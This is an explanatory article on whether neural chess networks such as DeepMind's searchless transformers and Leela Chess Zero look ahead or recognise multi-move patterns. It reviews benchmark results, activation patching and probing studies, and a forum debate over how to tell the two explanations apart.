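# Do chess networks plan? Learned look-ahead and pattern recognition

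## How chess networks play without search

Most chess engines, the programs that choose moves, are strong because they search. They try out moves, replies and further replies, then compare the final positions. Some neural networks now play strong chess without a separate search program. The network receives a position and outputs a move after a fixed amount of arithmetic. Researchers disagree about how it chooses that move. It may work out future moves internally, or it may recognise arrangements of pieces in which a certain move is usually good.

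### Search, networks and ratings

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine, uses alpha-beta search, which looks deeper and deeper into possible continuations and skips branches that cannot change the result. A small, fast neural network scores the positions it reaches. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0), the open-source project that recreated it, use Monte Carlo tree search instead. Their network has two outputs: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In each simulation, the search program follows a line of moves, preferring those with a high policy probability or good results so far, until it reaches a new position. It runs the network on that position and uses the value to update the results for the moves that led there. After several hundred simulations,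 it plays the move it has visited most. Both methods are explicit search, in which a program separate from the network plays out many continuations and compares the results.

Without the search program, only the network is left to choose a move. One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, has a fixed number of steps, so a drawn endgame gets as many as a complicated attack on the king. The simplest searchless player makes the move with the highest policy probability. Training still uses search, though. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, Leela's developers train the policy network to match the share of visits that the tree search gave each move, and the value network to match the result of the game. The policy network therefore learns to predict in one pass the outcome of a search that would take hundreds of passes, but it need not search to do so.

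Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and 400 points about 91%, but ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable. The other common measure is performance on puzzles. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes puzzles in which one sequence of moves wins. This is normally the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. The player has to find one side's moves while the puzzle supplies the replies, so a network gets a new forward pass at every turn. A "move" here is one turn by one player, so what chess players call "mate in three" takes five moves.

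The smothered mate, an old chess trick, shows why the question is hard. Black's king is on h8 behind its own pawns, with a rook on f8. White moves the queen to g8, protected by a knight on h6, so the rook has to capture it. The knight then moves to f7 with checkmate, because Black's own pieces block the king's every escape.

A network could arrive at the queen sacrifice through look-ahead, internal search or a multi-move pattern, and the move would be the same in each case. Look-ahead means choosing the present move by representing and using later moves from at least one line of play. The choice of the queen move would then depend on some internal representation of the knight landing on f7. Internal search is look-ahead that also compares several lines within the network, such as the sacrifice and a quieter continuation. A multi-move pattern is a learned configuration of pieces that signals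 a sequence of moves without the network working the sequence out. For example, the network may have learned to play the queen to g8 when the king is cornered, a knight is on h6 and the queen can reach g8.

### DeepMind's searchless transformers

The best-known chess networks that play without search come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The paper tests whether a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn a chess engine's evaluations well enough to do without the engine's search.

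They took 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million distinct positions. For every legal move in each position they gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second. That produced 15.3 billion action-values, an action-value being the estimated win percentage after a given move in a given position. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the conversion from a score c is

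win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c)),

so an advantage of one pawn comes to about 59%. Every forced mate counts as 100%. The team released the whole collection as ChessBench and trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on it.

A chess network can be trained to predict action values, state values or expert moves, and each target yields a different player. In action-value prediction, the network receives a position and one legal move and predicts the win percentage. The player runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times on average, and picks the best move. In state-value prediction, the network receives only a position. The player runs it on the position that follows each legal move and picks the move whose resulting position is worst for the opponent. In behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict Stockfish's preferred move, so the player needs only one forward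 pass per move.

The term "searchless" therefore fits some of these players better than others. The state-value player evaluates every position one move ahead, which is a search of depth one. The action-value network is not given the position after the move, so it has to account for the move's consequences internally, but an outside program still compares about 30 separate evaluations. DeepMind's headline results come from the action-value player. Only the behavioural-cloning player and Leela's policy network choose a move in one pass.

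The bot also got a little help from Stockfish during games. All forced mates carry the same label, so the network wasn't trained to prefer short ones. In one game, the 9-million-parameter version passed over a mate in three for a mate in five. Such a player has no record of its earlier choices, so it can switch between winning plans until it is no longer winning. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had the bot play Stockfish's choice among its top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. Stockfish's help can't explain how the bot reached winning positions, but it did help the bot convert them into wins.

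For the main comparison, each pair of players played 400 games. Each player also attempted 10,000 puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was correct.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 9M parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind transformer, 270M parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
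| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

The 270M model almost equals AlphaZero with search on puzzles, and still finishes about 400 points behind its own teacher. Leela's rows are more telling, because the same network stands behind all of them. Explicit search adds 566 points to the policy network, so whatever goes on inside one forward pass is no substitute for 400 simulations. A single move of outside help already matters a lot: the value network, which gets to evaluate each position one move ahead, fails on 4.1% of the puzzles where the policy network fails on 11.4%. (The two outputs have different training targets, so the extra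 move may not account for the whole difference.)

A transformer works through its layers in order, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that it could use them to carry out the successive steps of an iterative procedure such as search, so more layers would allow more steps. They varied the number of layers in small models while holding the parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth therefore helped up to a point, although the dip at 4 layers suggests that some of the variation comes from how well each training run went. The improvement with depth doesn't show that the networks search, because a network that assembles complicated patterns out of simple ones would also need depth.

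Size helped more steadily, with accuracy rising from 88.9% at 9 million parameters to 94.5% at 136 million and 95.4% at 270 million. Larger models needed enough data, however, and those with 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games. Networks trained to predict action-values solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for state-values and 65.7% for behavioural cloning. Much of this difference came from the amount of training data, since each position supplies about 30 action-values and only one state-value. When the team gave all three the same number of training examples, the action-value and state-value players were level, about 250 Elo above behavioural cloning. The team attributes the remaining gap to a best move carrying less information than a win percentage.

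### What the puzzle scores rule out

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain these results, because new games constantly produce positions that were not in the training data. They infer that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. They also propose that large transformers are a general technique for approximating algorithms, and more than "mere" statistical pattern recognisers.

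A lookup table of stored boards would fail nearly all the puzzles, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training set. The overlap was higher, 14.7%, for positions from ordinary games, but the shared positions were mostly common early ones.

Solving positions that weren't in the training data doesn't show that a network calculates. The smothered mate on f7 can arise in countless positions that differ only in an irrelevant pawn on the other side of the board. A network that had learned the general pattern would solve all of them without having seen any of them before, and so would a network that calculates. The overlap figure separates memorized positions from general skill, but it doesn't show what that skill consists of. Training also rewarded the network for approximating Stockfish's outputs, not its procedure, and the puzzle scores measure the same thing.

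One of the team's own tests hints that the model depends on familiar positions. In Fischer random chess, the rules are nearly the same but the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order. Against bots, the 9M model was rated 2054 on Lichess at normal chess but only 1539 at Fischer random. That is a large drop for a player supposed to be running a general algorithm. It isn't decisive, because look-ahead also relies on evaluating the positions it reaches, and that evaluation may have failed. Later work retrained the 270M model and tested it on even stranger positions.

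### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

The original title was based on a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents. The same model was rated 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer possible reasons for the gap. Unlike bots, humans resign lost positions, the two groups rarely play each other, and bots punish the model's occasional tactical blunders more reliably.

Critics replied that a grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international federation, in slow over-the-board play, and that Lichess ratings run hundreds of points higher. Blitz also favours a network of this kind, because having less time weakens a human's play but not the network's. A co-author answered online that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people of all levels, and at least one critic softened his view. The published paper reports 174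 games against humans for the 270M model and does not include the grandmaster match.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also applies the label "grandmaster-level" to the policy network of BT4, a later Leela network, and reports five wins in five games against a human rated above 2100. That is weak evidence of grandmaster strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, work with the same network and prefer "master", because nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. "Master" seems the fairer description. The choice of label matters little to the question of whether the networks plan, since master-level play needs explaining too.

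### Leela without its search

The Leela network in DeepMind's table is called T82, and published descriptions of its architecture conflict. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network, the older design in which each square takes in information only from its neighbours at each step. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues treat the network they examined as a transformer in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), the first study to look for future moves inside Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies that network as T82.

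Leela's own documents show that T82 is a transformer. Lc0's *Best Networks* gives its full name as T82-768x15x24h, where "24h" stands for 24 attention heads, the components that move information between squares in a transformer. The same list puts every network under the column headings "Filters" and "Blocks", which are convolutional terms, even though BT4 is certainly a transformer. Those headings are probably why T82 was mistaken for a convolutional network. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* names a different network, T78, as the project's strongest convolutional model, and gives the transformer BT3 the same width, depth and number of heads as T82. The table's 2292 Elo and 88.6% of puzzles solved are therefore a transformer's results, and researchers later examined the internals of that same network.

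A network's design affects what it can compute in one forward pass. In a convolutional network, information about a piece on h8 takes at least seven steps to reach a1. In Leela's transformers, each of the 64 squares is a separate unit of input, and attention can link any two of them in one layer. The developers also added a component that adjusts these links to the position, so the network can treat squares a knight's or a rook's move apart as close together. By the project's own measure, BT4's policy network is 270 Elo stronger than T78's, with slightly fewer parameters.

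Soon after DeepMind's paper came out, Lc0 (2024) tested Leela's networks on 1,000 hard Lichess puzzles, rated 2200 to 2800, and compared the results with DeepMind's published scores. Leela's BT4 network solved more of them with one pass per move than DeepMind's 270M model had with a pass for every legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison of a 191-million-parameter Leela transformer, DeepMind's models and an older convolutional Leela network, using a single tournament and DeepMind's own 10,000 puzzles. Choosing moves by its policy, the Leela transformer reached 2374 Elo, against 2299 for the 270M model. It solved slightly fewer puzzles (93.5% against 94.2%) but needed about a fiftieth of the computation per move. When it instead chose moves by the value of the position one move ahead, it reached 2466 Elo and solved 97.2% of the puzzles.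 The convolutional network reached 2096 Elo by policy and 2168 by value.

These networks have also strengthened the full engine. With the transformer in place of the convolutional network, Leela with search gained over 100 Elo, and versions of it beat Stockfish in several online engine tournaments. Further progress in the network itself has been slow. According to a team update that Jung reposted in April (*Lc0 Status Update*, 2026), attempts to continue training BT4 through self-play had only brought it back to its previous strength.

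Miłosz and colleagues did get a little more out of it. They let BT4 play against itself without search, rewarding it for results, and gained at most about 17 Elo. Their measurements of the original network are more useful here. They tested it on forced mates of increasing length, requiring a move that kept the mate alive at every turn:

| Forced mate in | Solved by BT4's policy network |
|---|---|
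| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Some of this decline occurs because a longer mate offers more chances to go wrong, but the first move also seems harder to find when the mate is further away. After the right first move and a reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four at most. If those remaining positions are about as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five roughly 75% of the time, compared with 99% for a mate in two. Look-ahead with a limited reach would produce this decline, but so would learned multi-move patterns, because long combinations are rarer and more varied than short ones and training offers fewer examples of each.

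A network can also get better at puzzles while getting worse at play. As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo. Studies of Leela's internals rely almost entirely on tactical puzzles, so the mechanisms they find may matter much less in ordinary games.

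## Signs of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues looked inside Leela for signs of the moves that would follow the one it chose. In their example puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6 (the 1st move). Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn (the 2nd move), which opens the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate (the 3rd move). If Leela finds the knight move by look-ahead, the network should represent the rook's move to h4, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that representation.

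### Where a move is stored

The T82 network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats the 64 squares the way a language model treats tokens (words or parts of words), so each square has its own list of 768 numbers, called activations, at every layer. A researcher can therefore change the activations for h4 without changing those for the other 63 squares. Each of the 360 attention heads, 24 to a layer, computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much information each square takes in from every other square.

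The last step of the network suggests where to look for moves. To score a move from square s to square t, the network turns the final activations on s into one vector, a, and those on t into another, b, and multiplies them:

score(s → t) = a_s · b_t

It then discards illegal moves and converts the scores into probabilities. The score of the knight move therefore depends only on the knight's present square and g6. To affect that score, anything the network has computed about the rest of the board has to reach one of those two squares by the final layer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* measured this in the later network BT4. Over 1,000 positions, the internal features that most affected the chosen move were increasingly found on the move's source and target squares, and almost entirely there by layer 14.

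Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store later moves on their own squares too. Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game along with the current one, and it is hard to alter a whole history consistently. So before testing their guess, they retrained the network to work from the current position alone, and it played as well as before.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

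Plenty of positions can be played well without look-ahead, and the team does not claim that Leela uses it everywhere. To find positions that probably require it, they used a second Leela network, Little Demon 2, which is convolutional and has only 390,000 parameters. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves, and kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

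- Little Demon 2 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less, so the solution was hard to find.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, so there was a known line to look for inside it.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so the reply was obvious and the 3rd move was predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, were left. The team excluded most of the others because the small network could solve them. They set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the later results.

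The same small network helped prepare the main experiment, which uses activation patching. The researcher runs the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one, then copies one activation from the altered run into the original run, which then continues. If the right move loses probability, the network depended on the information that the copy overwrote. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that this method detects only the parts of the network that deal with the difference between the two inputs. The choice of altered position therefore determines what the experiment can find.

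Jenner and colleagues wanted changes to the board that ruin the best move for a reason that is easy to miss. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a board if the change cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They dropped changes that made the position much better for the player, because these often just offered a more attractive move, such as taking a free queen. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

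In the example, the change is an extra pawn on h6, between h4 and Black's cornered king, where it would block the rook's check. The knight move looks much the same as before, but the checkmate that followed it no longer works.

### Overwriting the rook's square

The team patched one square at one layer at a time. In the example, patching has the largest effect on h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The effects on h6 and g6 are unsurprising, since h6 is the only square where the two boards differ and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6. The effect on h4 needs more explanation, because that square is the same on both boards and the knight move doesn't involve it.

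The pattern holds across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so this reduction takes it to −1.88. Converting back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. The same reduction would take a move from 90% to about 58%.

For comparison, the team excluded the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, then took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because the comparison square is chosen in each puzzle for having the largest effect, whereas the solution fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance.

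The team found no similar sign of the opponent's reply and isn't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the 1st move look worse. The team also doesn't know why target squares matter so much more than source squares, such as d4 in the example.

However, finding no effect from patching is only weak evidence that the network lacks the information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that overwriting one component may change nothing if another can do the same job. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, decoded information about the opponent's moves from the same network even though patching showed no clear direct effect.

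### Attention heads that connect the moves

If the network uses the information it holds on h4 to choose the knight move, that information has to move to another square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that the 12th head of the 12th layer, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). They describe this as moving information "backward in time", although both squares are on the present board and the transfer happens within one forward pass.

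To test whether this connection matters, they ablated it, setting that single weight to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching to ablation, mainly because researchers can use it to change some features of the input while holding others fixed. They add that ablation tends to push a network further from its normal states. That is less of a concern here because it is not unusual for an attention weight to be close to zero.

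The head's location also fits the patching results. The 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square dominates after layer 12. Removing a particular one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights can spoil a correct solution. In most puzzles, though, the loss was smaller than 1.5, so either the information has other routes or the network often doesn't need it.

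Look-ahead would also have to account for what the rook does once it arrives. Leela has many heads whose weights follow the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square exchanges information mainly with squares a knight's move away. The team inspected the weights in random positions and counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They called these piece movement heads and suspected that the network uses them to analyse the consequences of a future move.

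They tested this by cutting the flow of information out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. For the knight puzzle, this means zeroing every weight that leads out of h4 in the rook heads, except the one to d4. Sparing that weight still lets the network represent the rook's move itself, just not its effects. The experiment used only puzzles with a principal variation of more than three moves, so that there was something left to analyse after the 3rd. (The knight puzzle illustrates the cut but was too short to count.)

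In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Making the same cut in the heads for other pieces, or cutting the flow out of a random square, had little effect. The 60% isn't comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because this ablation removes weights from up to 29 heads at once. The team acknowledges that piece movement heads probably do simpler jobs as well. But the controls show that the damage depends on both the square and the type of piece, which general disruption would not explain.

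### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues gave theirs the same form as the calculation by which L12H12 matches one square with another. Write h_y for the activations on square y after a certain layer, and t1 and t3 for the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The probe's probability that the 3rd move lands on y is

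Pr(t3 = y | t1) = softmax_y [ (U h_y) · (V h_t1) + c ].

Here U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32, c is a learned constant, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares the activations on g6 with those on every square and should give h4 the highest score. A separate probe of the same form starts from the 3rd move's target square and predicts the source square, d4.

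The probe therefore receives the 1st move's target square, which Leela's own output supplies, and Leela's activations for the starting position. It does not receive the position after the knight move. The team trained one probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The paper's abstract describes this as predicting the best move, but the accuracy the team plots is for the target square.

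*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the test on 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by the same rules and reached 90%. Both figures apply to puzzles with one winning line and an obvious reply. An ordinary position may have no single third move to predict.

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, recommend checking this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels, as well as testing it on a random network. Jenner and colleagues used only the random network. On a copy of Leela with random parameters, their probe reached 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares but far below the 92% it reached on the trained network, so the probe alone can't account for all of the accuracy. But a trained network also represents the present position far better than a random one,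 including details such as which squares are weakly defended, and the probe may compute some of the answer from that.

Even a move that the network represents may play no part in its decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), Jenner called the probing result very suggestive but said that it would be unclear how to interpret by itself. Removing what the probe detects often harms Leela's play, but so do random changes to the activations. The team also had no results in which adding a signal taken from the probe made Leela choose a different move. The causal evidence therefore comes from patching and ablation.

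### The value network and the effect of captures

Leela's value network shares almost all of its computation with the policy network. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions on the value network, measuring the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the right move, and got similar results. Ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. The only new finding was that L14H3, a head in layer 14, seems very important to the value output. Because the two networks share so much computation, these results are hardly an independent confirmation, but they do show that information about the 3rd move affects Leela's estimate of its chances as well as its choice of move.

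The results depend more on the type of puzzle. In the knight puzzle, the first and second moves have the same target square, because Black captures the knight on g6. The same is true of 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original collection. Selecting puzzles that a weak network fails to solve favours sacrifices, which such a network rarely finds.

Nearly all the effects were much stronger in puzzles where the two moves shared a target square. Most kept the same general pattern when the target squares differed, but the L12H12 result did not. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The team checked whether the head was sending the information to the 2nd move's target square instead, but that connection mattered even less. L12H12 may have a different and less important function in these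 puzzles.

Cruz found the same dependence using finer categories of move sequences. When the first two moves shared a target square and the 3rd went elsewhere, patching L12H12 had the largest effect of any head, lowering the log odds by 0.73. Two heads in layer 11 mattered more than L12H12 when all three moves landed on the same square. No single head had a strong effect when the 2nd move landed on a different square from the 1st. Cruz also extended the analysis to the 5th and 7th moves.

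The best-known part of the mechanism therefore appears mainly in sacrifices and exchanges. Puzzles of the other kind make up just over half of the original collection, and it is much less clear how Leela connects their moves. The patching result is more general, since patching the 3rd move's target square has an unusually large effect in both groups.

### Look-ahead is not yet search

Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree, but settled for the broader claim that the network represents specific moves it is likely to make later and uses them to decide what to play now. The paper's title calls this "look-ahead". Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line in each puzzle, so their experiments can't show whether Leela also compares lines, as search would require. A network could examine its most promising line and fall back on some safe move if the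 line failed, which would be look-ahead without internal search.

Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test on a few positions in which either of two moves began a mating sequence. When the team intervened on one of the moves, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation dropped by more than expected from the two separate effects, so the network may have represented that either move was enough. They never found a way to collect many such positions, so the evidence remains anecdotal.

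The algorithm is also unknown. Leela might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook mate, and find a move that prepares it, or it might start from candidate moves and evaluate each by its best follow-up. Jenner said the experiments don't distinguish between the two. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports finding the same kind of look-ahead in BT4 by a different method. It describes a more complete chain of computation, but the evidence is a single worked position.

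Jenner told Filan that even some of the selected puzzles show no effect, but that where effects occur they tend to be large, often cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%. He guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that simpler heuristics are often enough to choose the move. Nobody has tested this guess on ordinary positions, and the paper lists its reliance on unusually complex positions among its main limitations. The interventions don't show how the information on h4 got there, since a learned multi-move pattern would also need to register whether the rook can use that square.

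## The pattern-recognition objection and tests on unfamiliar positions

The main objection to this evidence comes from p.b., a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, the forum where Jenner posted a summary of the paper. In a comment there, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. accepts the measurements but offers a different explanation, that Leela may have learned many multi-move patterns.

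### How a pattern could produce the same results

p.b. describes how a network might learn the knight sacrifice from the example puzzle. It starts with a rough rule: moving the knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first the rule also recommends sacrifices that fail. With more training the network learns the exceptions. The sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, for example, or if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

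A network that uses this rule needs information about whether the rook can safely go to h4. Overwriting what it stores on h4 would therefore lower the probability of the knight move, as it does in Leela, even if the network never calculated the line. p.b. concludes that these methods can't separate the two explanations even in principle. Any network that gets such positions right must have the information about h4, and the disagreement is over how the network produces it.

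This weakens an argument that Jenner made on the AXRP podcast. Because the patching effect was so large, he thought it unlikely that the 3rd move's target square just happened to matter for heuristic reasons. But on p.b.'s account, the pattern depends on exactly that square, so one would expect a large effect. Jenner also said that it was hard to rule out other explanations.

The attention heads are harder to explain as pattern recognition. L12H12 moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's in many different puzzles. If Leela had learned a set of unrelated patterns, there would be no particular reason to expect one head to serve so many of them, though one could. Another LessWrong author, Sodium, was undecided between the two explanations in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024), and noted that if Leela relies on specialised patterns, L12H12 would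 move this information only within learned patterns.

The explanations predict different behaviour when a combination of features is missing from the training data. Suppose no training position showed a piece blocking the rook's checkmate on h4. Either kind of network might still compute that a bishop on d2 can reach h6, since that is useful in many other positions. But the pattern network would never have learned that the bishop's access to h6 makes the sacrifice fail, so it would play the knight move anyway. A network with look-ahead would follow the line as far as the bishop's block and reject the move.

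### A continuum or two different abilities

Jenner replied that patterns and general algorithms lie on a continuum. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for those exact squares, or in a form that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn the broader rule that the pawn on h7 can't safely leave the h-file and so doesn't really protect g6, whichever piece White wants to put there. Similarly, a network that has seen the bishop's block once might apply it only to rook mates on h4, to rook mates anywhere on the h-file, to all rook mates, or even to a rook trapping a queen.

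Jenner put a player that relies on simple tree search, with no complex heuristics, at the far end of this continuum. Its success depends only on how deep and how branching a problem is. He doesn't expect any real player, including humans, to be there, and he guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. He took the attention heads in particular as a sign that Leela uses the same mechanisms to consider future moves in many kinds of position.

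p.b. answered that everything Jenner had described, short of the far end, was still pattern recognition, however broad the patterns. Look-ahead, for p.b., means following a line to see what is there, which can give near certainty about a mating combination that nobody has seen before. Patterns can't do this for deep combinations, because there are so many that almost every one is new. p.b. also appealed to experience. A strong player would make the knight sacrifice instantly in a blitz game after checking a few conditions, whereas calculating takes deliberate effort.

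As p.b. pointed out, the objection works even without a sharp boundary, if some region of the continuum is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the patching results. That seems right, so the patching results alone can't establish look-ahead. But Jenner's continuum also makes the pattern explanation hard to refute. If a pattern can be broad enough to cover every rook mate and every way of blocking one, its predictions come close to those of short-range look-ahead.

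### Removing one motif from the training data

p.b. proposed an experiment to tell the explanations apart. Researchers would train a network to predict two things about a position: the best move, and whether there is a forced checkmate. They would pick one tactical motif, such as the smothered mate, and remove every example of it from the checkmate data while leaving it in the move data. The trained network would then play the right moves in a smothered mate without ever having learned that such positions end in mate.

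If the network relies on patterns, it should fail to predict these mates, whereas if it looks ahead, it can use its own move predictions to follow the line and recognise the final position as checkmate. p.b. expected the network to predict few or none of the mates.

Jenner expected the network to predict the mates correctly if the motif was very narrow. He was much less sure about a broad motif, such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen mates a king shut in behind its own pawns. He still thought success was plausible for a broad motif if the two outputs were simple final steps on top of shared layers, but less likely the more computation each output did separately.

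His answer also shows why success would be hard to interpret. Learning to play the smothered mate might give the shared layers a general signal that a sacrifice works. The checkmate output could have learned from other motifs to rely on that signal, in which case it would get the smothered mate right without following the line. Failure on a broad motif would be more informative and would favour p.b.

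### Leela on composed problems

The proposed experiment requires control over the training data, but p.b. realised that something similar was possible with the existing Leela network because it outputs both a policy and a value. If the policy network picks the first move of a combination because Leela has found the mate, the value network should give a high chance of winning, whereas if it picks the move by pattern recognition, the value could be moderate or low.

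In September 2024 p.b. published the results of this test. It used composed problems, which people invent as artistic challenges and which seldom look like positions from games. Composers usually want a first move that is hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, discarded those with invented rules, and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training doesn't reward. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems in which a single move wins. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

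Leela's policy network found the first move in just over half of the problems. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so choosing at random would succeed about 3% of the time. p.b. called the network "pretty amazing" but gave several arguments that it was guessing.

One result was that Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates are harder for people and for search engines. p.b. suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to make beautiful. The value network also put the chance of winning at only about 40% on average for mates that the policy network had solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for unsolved ones, when the correct figure is 100% for both. People become much more confident when they spot a mate, but there was no group of solved problems in which the value jumped. A player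 who has seen a forced mate can also ignore material (the total worth of the pieces), but when White was far enough behind in material, the average chance of winning fell to zero even in problems whose first move Leela had found.

p.b.'s interpretation was that Leela recognises many tactical motifs that might combine into an attack, and judges the position's potential from them, without determining whether a particular combination works.

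The depth result is the weakest of these arguments. Miłosz and colleagues found the opposite trend on ordinary Lichess puzzles, where a later Leela network solved longer mates less often. They required every move of the solution to be right, while p.b. required only the first, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The trend seems to depend on how the problems were chosen. Still, p.b.'s result suggests that on composed problems, a natural-looking first move helps Leela more than a short solution does.

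The values are better evidence, and a rough calculation indicates how much look-ahead they leave room for. Suppose that Leela sees the mate in a share s of the solved problems and values those at 100%, and that it values the rest at 30%, like the unsolved ones. An average of 40% then requires

30 + 70s = 40, so s = 1/7, or about 14%.

The true share could be lower, since the solved problems may have looked better for White anyway, or higher, if Leela gives less than 100% to a mate it has found. The calculation also assumes that whatever Leela finds is available to both the policy and value networks, but researchers have since found that the value network often favours a solution that the policy rejects.

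### Luck, selection and common ground

Jenner largely accepted that Leela was guessing on these problems. He thought they were so hard that Leela often found the first move by "luck", meaning that the move looked natural for reasons unrelated to why it won. He denied that this was much evidence about the puzzles in his own study. Jenner and colleagues had got noisy results on ordinary tactics puzzles, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of them. The results were cleaner after they filtered the puzzles with the weaker network. On the puzzles that remained, finding the first move was better evidence that Leela had noticed the tactic.

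He predicted that on p.b.'s problems, the weak network would give the right first move a substantial probability. Leela would be much less confident than on his puzzles, and would often get later moves wrong after finding the first. He also expected patching and ablation to have smaller effects. Nobody tested these predictions before the discussion ended.

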